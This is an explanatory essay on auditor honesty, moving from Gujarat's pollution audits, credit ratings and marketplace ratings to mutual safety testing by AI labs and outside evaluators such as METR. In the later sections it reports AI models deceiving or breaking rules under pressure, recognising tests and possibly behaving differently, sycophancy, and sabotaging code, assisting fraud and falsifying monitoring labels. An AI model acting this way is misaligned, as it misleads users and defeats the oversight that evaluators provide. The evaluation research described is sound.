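The experiment covered all 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that had to submit this kind of audit. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

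Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was, but not which plants the engineers would visit.

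In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. They scored each auditor by the average gap between the audit readings and the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
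| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Suspended particles: plants just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Suspended particles: plants just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Auditors also reported pollution levels more accurately. Under the old system their readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system removed about 70% of that gap.

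By the same figures, the audits became much more informative. Under the old system, 44% of all readings were really over the limit. If auditors made mistakes only in the plants' favour, 34% of the readings they reported as compliant were over it too, so the regulator could learn little from a favourable report. Under the new system, 38% of all readings were over the limit, compared with 8% of those reported as compliant. The 34% and 8% are minimums, because if auditors also reported some violations wrongly, there must have been more false reports of compliance. Some disagreement is also innocent, since pollution varies from day to day.

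Better auditors do not explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. A stricter comparison that also accounts for each plant's true pollution found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive. Kusterer and Sliwka's laboratory experiment similarly found that the consequences of a rating mattered more than the rater's generosity.

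About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, with no clear difference between the systems. Some of the dirtiest plants may have chosen to risk a penalty rather than file. The figures on honesty therefore cover only submitted audits, and a regulator would also need to watch for missing ones.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems, whether or not they had filed reports. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a standard error of 0.10. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution was only 0.05 lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that ran the study, describes the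 overall result as a 28% cut in emissions.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly, and most of these plants remained over the limit. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses when it found a plant less than 50% over the limit, but more than 70% when it found one above ten times the limit.

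A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.06. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad. Still, the evidence that auditors became more honest is much stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

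Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The benefit depended on a regulator willing to punish serious violations. Honest attestations of AI systems would likewise change little if no customer or regulator acted on an unfavorable one.

### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and had too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore shows that the combination worked, but not whether any one part would work alone.

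Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors were better paid but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and still file false reports. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measurement.

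Payments for accuracy began a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. During the first year, reported pollution gradually fell under the new system, probably because plants were cleaning up. When the payments began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that the payments made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomize the payments, and something else may have changed at the same time.

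The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Auditors of plants under the old system reported more accurately if engineers had recently back-checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors realized that a back-check could happen anywhere. Back-checks also made auditors answer to someone who did not want a particular result. In Mero and Motowidlo's experiment, this kind of accountability made students more accurate.

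The flat fee made honest audits affordable, but higher pay alone is unlikely to have persuaded auditors to do them. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than under the old system, while taking all the measurements cost them about 26,000 more. An average auditor who had been skipping measurements would therefore have earned slightly less by doing the job properly.

Back-checks work only when someone can repeat the measurement. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes the thing being inspected and checks whether the inspector reports the change. In an AI audit, this would mean planting a defect, or "seeded flaw", to test whether the assessor finds and reports it.

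The trial also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could eventually collude with auditors, which would make the measure of honesty unreliable.

### A third credit rating agency

If clients can choose among more auditors, the auditors may compete by being more accurate or more lenient. Credit ratings, which are agencies' judgements of how likely borrowers are to repay a debt, provide a test of which happens. Investors use ratings for free, while the borrower usually pays and wants a high one. Two American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the market.

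A third agency, Fitch, then grew through new investment and mergers. In the typical industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, for example, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in much of transport. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this uneven growth to compare how the two older agencies' ratings changed across industries, after removing general trends and lasting differences between industries.

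Where Fitch's share rose, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and predicted default less accurately. In one version of the analysis, Becker and Milbourn compared companies that Standard & Poor's considered risky with those it considered safe. The risky companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share.

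Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else might have caused both its growth and the worse ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities and found that Fitch's share did not follow an industry's profits or borrowing. Companies' accounts predicted default as well where Fitch had a large share as elsewhere, which suggests that companies there were not harder to judge. The bonds Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, so it was not picking only the best borrowers. These checks make competition a likely cause, but they are weaker evidence than the random assignment in Gujarat.

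One explanation is that borrowers might threaten to move to a more generous agency, though few can have done so, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did. The other is that competition reduced the profits the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it.

Competition may not always have this effect. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of ratings of government debt, reports evidence of a weaker tendency to inflate ratings for market share. Governments and companies may differ as clients, so the corporate result does not mean that a second or third AI assessor must make attestations worse, but it is a reason not to rely on competition alone to keep assessors honest.

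Who pays for a rating also matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

### Auditors who have been there before

An auditor who returns to the same client knows where to look, but may also become friendly with the staff or reluctant to admit having missed something the first time. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied this using nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 factories around the world that supply large brands. In these audits, private auditors check whether a factory follows a code of conduct on working conditions. The researchers looked for features of an audit that were associated with the number of violations it reported.

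Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, were all male, or were paid by the supplier instead of the buyer. The payment result matches the Gujarat experiment, and the experience result resembles the pattern in emergency medicine, where doctors who write few letters give higher ratings.

The study compares audits with each other and has no back-checks to show which were right. A returning team might report fewer violations because the factory had corrected those found on the last visit. Suppliers who pay for their own audits may also run better factories. But there is no obvious reason why factories with less-trained auditors would have better working conditions, so at least some of the differences probably come from the auditors.

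Familiarity with a client can bias auditors regardless of who pays them. Duflo and colleagues discuss research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and co-authors, who argue that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try. If so, a regulator that pays auditors from a central fund but lets them stay with the same client for many years would solve only part of the problem.

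Changing auditors frequently also gives them less time to learn about each client. A pollution auditor can take a sample at an unfamiliar plant in a day, whereas a financial auditor may need months to understand a company's accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such cases. AI assessors who need time to learn a developer's systems would face the same trade-off between knowing the client well and staying independent of it.

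### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of client-paid auditing argue that an auditor has to protect its reputation. If readers stop believing its reports, clients will have no use for them and will hire someone else. According to Becker and Milbourn, Standard & Poor's was still telling investors in 2007 that its reputation mattered more than its revenues.

The argument works if an auditor would lose more from being caught than it gains by being lenient. Suppose a lenient report earns an auditor 10, and its reputation is worth 100 in future profits. Honesty is more profitable if leniency has more than a 10% chance of destroying that reputation. If a competitor cuts those future profits to 50, the threshold rises to 20%. Reputation therefore deters leniency best when mistakes are discovered quickly and trusted auditors expect large profits for many years. Mistakes in credit ratings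 are slow to emerge because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. Fitch's growth may also have reduced the future profits that rating agencies could expect from a good reputation.

In Gujarat, mistakes were almost never discovered because nobody repeated the measurements and the regulator hardly used the reports. The market was also competitive and fairly easy to enter, which kept profits low. More importantly, the plants chose the auditors, and most plants wanted leniency. An auditor could therefore gain business by being known as lenient, as long as the regulator did not disqualify it.

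Reputation did keep a few auditors honest. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo et al., 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 of the 45 audit firms at plants under the old system. Fifteen of the 17 reported, on average, less pollution than the back-checks found, and for seven the difference was statistically significant. The other two were roughly accurate. The worst firm's readings were 1.5 standard deviations too low. The head of the regulator told the researchers that the regulator knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

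Accurate auditors may have stayed in business because a clean plant could show it had nothing to hide by hiring an auditor the regulator trusted. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, and their clients received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The difference in pay could be due to chance, because the comparison includes only 17 auditors. The link between accuracy and penalties was about as strong among plants that were assigned an auditor at random, so the choices of clean plants cannot fully explain it.

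A strict AI assessor might find a similar niche among developers with good safety records. This would help readers identify those developers, if readers could tell strict assessors from lenient ones. But it would not make the other assessors stricter, and most plants in Gujarat did not hire an accurate auditor.

### What Gujarat adopted

The pollution board approved the researchers' recommendations in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the High Court to agree. That year the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state. Software now matches auditors to plants so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice.

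The approved plan included back-checks, but 3ie found that the board had not introduced them by 2019. Officials reviewed the audit reports instead of sending engineers to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have delayed the back-checks.

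The state thus adopted a version that the experiment had not tested. Duflo and colleagues' reasoning implies that a plant can still pay its auditor secretly under random assignment and a fixed fee, and that nobody is likely to notice without back-checks. No one appears to have repeated the experiment or measured how accurate the audits have been since 2015.

Pollution boards in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but kept letting plants certify their own compliance. Neither state had a system of outside auditors to build on. India's National Clean Air Programme encouraged states to adopt the scheme, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in its guidance on independent verification.

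In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar them from checking their own earlier work or accepting gifts from a client. But another clause lets auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company they audit, and the rules do not explain how this fits with random assignment. They leave fees to later guidelines. They create an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but do not require it to back-check any particular share of audits.

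*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the audits as a way to curb illegal mining, the news agency ANI reported in *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). Whether the audits work will depend partly on the guidelines, including whether companies can still negotiate the fee with their auditor.

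## When the two sides rate each other: online marketplaces and AI labs testing rival models

Factories in Gujarat could replace their auditors but could not publish audits of them. On many online marketplaces, buyers and sellers rate each other, and each may soften a rating in the hope of a kind one in return. In the summer of 2025, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic tried a similar exchange, testing each other's models and publishing the results.

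### Five stars for almost everyone

Marketplaces are useful for studying inflation because they keep millions of ratings over many years. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. The site they studied most closely, where employers hire freelancers, had more than 5 million transactions over more than ten years. Its average rating rose by about one star, on a five-star scale, in seven years.

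Such a rise leaves most ratings at or near the maximum, as other platforms show. According to figures collected by tutor2u, a British education site, the median seller on eBay had 100% positive feedback, and a seller with 98% was in the bottom tenth. Nearly 90% of trips with Uber's basic service in Chicago in early 2017 earned five stars. If 90% of ratings are five stars, their entropy is at most 0.67 bits, compared with 2.32 bits if passengers used all five ratings equally often.

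Nosko and Tadelis found that more eBay transactions ended in a dispute than in negative feedback, so some buyers who opened a dispute did not leave a bad rating. The high ratings could still be partly deserved, since platforms improve and bad sellers leave.

To separate inflation from improvement on the freelance site, Filippas and colleagues compared the star ratings with the written comments that employers left with them, which were less likely to inflate. If scores had risen only because employers were happier, the comments should have become warmer at the same rate. They became warmer, but by less. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an early version of the study, attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise to lower standards. The estimate is a minimum because written praise can inflate too. The method resembles the English regulator's analysis of degrees,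 but comments match ratings more closely than entry qualifications match degrees, because the same people write the comments and give the ratings.

The site also asked employers for a second rating, which it promised not to show to the freelancer or other employers. Almost 30% of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again still gave four or five stars in public. These employers knew the work was poor and chose not to say so publicly.

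Later the site began to use the private ratings publicly. Filippas and colleagues found that employers had been candid while the ratings were private, but scores began to inflate once they became public. This is some of the best evidence that inflation depends on who reads a rating. The employers, freelancers and kind of work stayed much the same, and the change was sudden, so a gradual improvement in the work cannot easily explain it.

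Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a model which assumes that leaving bad feedback has a downside for the rater, and that future buyers decide whether a score is bad by comparing it with the usual one. Together these assumptions produce the same discounting spiral as in recommendation letters. The downside may be retaliation, but it can also be guilt, such as when an employer feels bad about harming a freelancer's career.

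### Hiding each review until both are in

A platform can let buyers and sellers read each other's reviews only after writing their own, so that a seller can't give a buyer a bad rating in response to a complaint. Without this rule, the risk of retaliation can keep buyers from complaining. Suppose a buyer gains 1 point from making an honest complaint but loses 5 if the seller retaliates with a bad rating. The buyer should then keep quiet whenever the chance of retaliation is above 20%.

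In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found signs of such reciprocity in feedback on eBay and other platforms, then tested remedies in small laboratory markets. One remedy kept both ratings hidden until both traders had submitted them, and another added a rating that only the buyer could give. These changes made feedback more accurate and led to more trust and more efficient trade.

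A rule meant to settle disputes can make retaliation worse. Some sites let two traders withdraw their negative feedback if both agree. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found in the laboratory that this gave traders a reason to leave negative feedback even when it was undeserved, because they could offer to withdraw it if the other trader did the same. Two AI labs that could negotiate over each other's drafts would have a similar opportunity to agree to drop criticisms of each other.

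Guests and hosts on Airbnb review each other. Before 2014, Airbnb published each review immediately, so the second person to write could reward or punish the first. It then tested a rule that hid each review until both people had written one, or until two weeks after checkout if only one had (*How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews*, Boston University). *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) compared users whom Airbnb had assigned to the new rule with users who stayed under the old one.

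Hiding the reviews reduced both retaliation and the exchange of compliments, and ratings fell as a result. People also wrote more reviews, partly because they had to submit one to see what the other person had written. But Fradkin reports in Platform Papers' *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that the researchers could not detect any effect on market outcomes, even with large samples. Guests apparently did not make noticeably better choices when reviews were more honest.

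A second Airbnb experiment suggests that harsher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. When the company paid guests to review places that had few reviews, the extra reviews were more negative than unprompted ones and less closely related to quality. The match between guests and homes also got slightly worse. Similarly, an AI assessor that criticized every system a little more would look tougher without helping customers choose between them.

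### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested

OpenAI (2025) calls its exchange with Anthropic the first major exercise of its kind. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can also do this. The labs ran the tests in June and early July and both published their reports on 27 August.

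All the models were already on sale. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, which lets customers' software send requests to a model. Both labs switched off some external safeguards, such as filters that would have interrupted the tests, but left the models' safety training in place. Each lab used its own internal tests with few changes.

OpenAI compared the Claude models with its own on every test, and it was frank about what might have tilted the comparison.

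| OpenAI's test | Result | What may have tilted it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly | Too easy to separate the best models |
| Obeying the developer over the user | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 | Testers had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models |
| Resisting known tricks for getting harmful answers | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead | Automatic grader marked Claude wrongly more often |
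| Tutoring without giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning strong; Opus 4 with reasoning far behind Sonnet | OpenAI left out a type of instruction that helps its own models |
| Facts about real people | Claude models made fewest errors but refused far more often | Models could not search the web |
| Deceiving or breaking rules under pressure | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did worse | Scenarios written to catch OpenAI's smaller models |

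Several of these biases favoured Claude. Testers who spend months looking for prompts that defeat their own model will find that model's weak points, and another company's model may have different ones. In the last test, for example, OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although it had written the scenarios to catch its own. Scenarios written to catch Claude might have produced a worse result for Anthropic.

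In the last test, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then had a strong reason to use it. Even a perfect record in such a scenario leaves some doubt, because a model that misbehaves 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without misbehaving. Opus 4 and o3 also sometimes worked out that they were being tested, so they could behave differently in ordinary use.

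The results on factual questions show how much an attestation depends on wording. In a second test of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, but the Claude models often declined to answer. If two models are each right half the time when they answer, then on 100 questions, one that always answers gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers, while one that declines 70 gives 15 of each. The same result could lead a friendly assessor to call the second model careful and a hostile one to call it useless. OpenAI credited the Claude models with knowing when they were unsure, but complained that refusing as many as 70% of questions made them less useful.

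### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's most serious findings concerned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* reports that both were more willing than Anthropic had expected to cooperate with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, making bombs and shopping on the dark web. Anthropic also found some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong, in every model it tested from both companies except o3.

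*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, states that Anthropic judged o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, meaning that o3 behaved more as its developers intended. But Anthropic considered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini "somewhat more concerning" than comparable Claude models (quoted in VentureBeat).

Overall, Anthropic was "not acutely concerned" about the most extreme dangers, such as sabotage or loss of control, from any of the models. It was "somewhat concerned" about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3. OpenAI gave no comparable verdict on Claude's safety. It ranked the models on each test and warned readers against sweeping conclusions.

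Anthropic's phrases are mild compared with the findings on terrorism and bombs. They could reflect politeness, or a sensible judgement that behaviour in artificial tests with safeguards removed is weak evidence about real harm. Readers cannot tell which from the phrases alone, and would learn more from the individual results.

### Partners and competitors

If the labs behaved like buyers and sellers on eBay, each would have reported favourably on the other in the hope of a favourable report in return. Some circumstances favoured this. There are only a few leading AI labs, so any two are likely to deal with each other again, and each can hurt the other by publishing a hostile report or refusing access for the next round. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products.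 TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, considered the events unrelated. Even so, the episode showed that one lab can easily cut off another's access.

The labs also published together, and each must have seen at least some of the other's results beforehand. OpenAI's report discusses what Anthropic had found in OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's report acknowledges what Anthropic had learned from OpenAI's findings. On Airbnb, by contrast, the new rule kept each review hidden until the other person had written one. There is no sign that either lab softened its report after seeing the other's, but the arrangement did not prevent them from doing so.

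heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* observes that the two teams praised each other. OpenAI thanked Anthropic for identifying areas where its models could improve, and Anthropic said that testing OpenAI's models had helped it improve its own tools. Most of this praise was for the exercise and not for the models, and scientists who work together often write this way. But both companies also had an interest in showing that the industry can check itself.

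Competition, however, gives a lab a reason to be harsh, since it may win customers by showing that its rival's model is dangerous. An ordinary auditor has no such reason. The rivalry has also become more open. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest", and that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to hold hands for a group photograph.

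Neither motive alone explains the reports well. A lab that wanted only to please its partner would not have reported that the partner's models helped to plan terrorist attacks, and one that wanted only to win customers would not have written that a competitor's model was better aligned than its own flagship. OpenAI could also have easily made Claude look worse by reporting only the scores from its automatic grader, which rated the Claude models below o3 and o4-mini at resisting harmful requests. Its researchers instead read many of the failures by hand, concluded that most of the difference came from the grader's mistakes, and published that conclusion with examples.

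Candid criticism also did fairly little harm in this round. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the reports came out, and answered several of Anthropic's criticisms by saying that GPT-5 had improved. A bad report matters less to a company that is already replacing the model. The same findings a week before a launch might have delayed the product, and the company would have had much more reason to argue over the wording.

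Rivalry also does little to expose faults that both labs share. A lab gains by exposing a flaw that only its competitor has. If its own models have the same flaw, publicity hurts both labs, and the competitor can point out the flaw in return. Anthropic did report sycophancy in its own models as well as OpenAI's, so the labs did not hide every shared fault, but readers cannot tell whether they left out others.

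### Limits of a single round

One published round shows that labs can publish unfavourable findings about each other, but it cannot show inflation, which is a change over time. It also cannot show whether the reports were lenient, because nobody repeated the tests independently at the time to see what each lab had missed or left out. Each lab chose its own tests, so it could have been lenient by leaving out those its partner was likely to fail.

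The first round may also be unusual, because both companies wanted to show that such an exercise was possible and journalists were certain to read the reports closely. Later rounds would attract less attention, and by then the researchers might know each other better. In factory audits, teams that had previously visited a supplier reported fewer violations.

A lab may also soften its report on a rival's model because it fears retaliation in the next round. Suppose exposing a serious flaw would bring the lab 3 units of benefit, and a hostile report in return would do it 10 units of harm. The lab gains by softening its report if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 30%. Keeping each report secret until both were finished would prevent retaliation in the same round but not in the next one. The same rule protects Airbnb's users better, because a guest may never meet the same host again.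 Regular testing would therefore give labs more reason to inflate their reports, though it would also give researchers the data to look for inflation.

Even with several rounds of testing, researchers could compare results over time only if some tests stayed the same. OpenAI says it keeps making its tests harder and moves on from any that models pass perfectly. This keeps scores from bunching near the maximum, but a 90% score on this year's test cannot be compared with a 90% score on last year's. The labs could solve this by repeating a few old tests each time, provided they kept the questions out of the models' training data.

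### A failed agreement and one-sided tests

No second exchange appears to have been published. In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to one. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of that report, gives the terms that the companies and their lawyers discussed earlier in the year. Under a legally binding contract, each lab would have tested the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, through an API and would have promised to keep none of the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, writes that the deal lapsed after reaching the contract stage.

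A binding contract could have made retaliation harder, for example by guaranteeing access for several rounds regardless of the findings. The terms that became public include no such guarantee. They also did not cover unreleased models, where a bad finding could still stop a launch.

Cooperation between competitors also carries a legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, in breach of American competition law. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It concerns the pace of development, not safety testing, but it may make company lawyers more nervous about any joint project.

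Labs can test each other's public models without an agreement, since anyone can pay for access. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sometimes withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several tests of competitors' models. In January 2026, Anthropic published new comparisons made with Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to invent test situations for other models. In July, it described models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI.

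These one-sided tests could help measure the effect of reciprocity. Researchers could take a model that a lab has tested both under an exchange and on its own initiative, remove the names from the reports, and ask independent readers how severe each one sounds. If the reports written under an exchange were consistently milder about similar behaviour, the labs were probably being lenient with their partners. The comparison would be imperfect because a lab testing without permission usually can't have the other company's safeguards switched off, and may find fewer problems for that reason alone.

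OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Common standards would make the labs' findings easier to compare. But if the members also assess each other, each will know that a company it criticizes may later assess it.

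## Outside evaluators' findings in AI model release documents

When two labs test each other's models, each can answer a favourable or harsh review with one of its own. Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research sell no rival model, so a developer cannot reward them with a favourable review in return, but it can refuse them access to its next model. Specialist testing firms and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test new models. Readers often first see outside evaluators' findings in a system card, the long document that a developer publishes with a new model.

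### How an evaluation reaches the public

The developer usually invites the evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

METR takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, it therefore does not depend on a fee from the company it assesses. It does need the company's permission to study an unreleased model or internal records, and losing that permission would make METR much less useful.

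Developers and governments describe the evaluator's job differently. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, says outside assessments supplement the work of a developer's own team and can help confirm the developer's safety claims "in appropriate contexts". The UK AISI, a government institute, considers it an advantage that outsiders can choose which risks to examine. An evaluator who only confirms claims will rarely find a danger that the developer did not think of.

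Evaluators' access is often short and partial. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, including its written reasoning, for a preliminary assessment in September 2026. METR ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. The back-checkers in Gujarat, by contrast, took their own samples.

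The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that testing through an API alone misses some of the most serious risks. It welcomes draft European rules that would give the European Commission access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) and to everything the developer's employees can use. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, has published shared guidance for third-party evaluators. Common methods make reports easier to compare, but guidance cannot oblige a developer to open its records.

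### Who controls the text

After an evaluator writes its findings, the developer often has some control over what is published. The terms governing METR's reports have varied widely.

| Report | Developer's power over the text | What METR reported about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Could approve or refuse disclosure of non-public evidence | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
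| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | No change to conclusions or tone |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |
| Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes to wording and method |
| AI acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

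Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's first *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each also received a private report. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control over the public report.

Reviewing a draft for trade secrets is reasonable, and METR defends the practice. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that an earlier review by OpenAI had removed details of a checklist, some longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. Such a list helps readers judge how much information they are missing, but they still have to rely on the evaluator's account.

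The November report shows how much a redaction can matter even when it leaves the conclusion intact. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

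METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz infers in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a commentary on the report, that METR had a stronger case than it could print. If so, the redactions made an alarming finding look weaker than METR believed it to be, although METR had not softened its verdict.

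The same access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was literally true, but only someone who had read both versions could have pointed out how little it conveyed.

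### How developers summarise the findings

A customer may read only the developer's summary of an outside evaluation. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the models' effect on its own research was in line with current trends, and added that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". That sentence omits that METR called its assessment preliminary and drew much of its evidence from Anthropic. Both conclusions relied on the same 212 benchmark scores, which made them likely to agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the quotation suggests.

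METR's note about its independence, including Anthropic's right to edit the text, is at the top of METR's web page, so someone who reads only the half-sentence about the finding in a system card may never see it. The detailed results can also be hard to find. One Claude system card, for example, puts outside testing of the model's alignment on pages 83 to 85.

Readers can also think an evaluator confirmed more than it did. OpenAI's safety policy sets two thresholds for AI that could speed up its own development, "High" and, above it, "Critical". In June 2026 METR (2026) concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the model did not reach High, which is a more reassuring claim than METR's and one that METR did not endorse.

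### METR's verdicts, one after another

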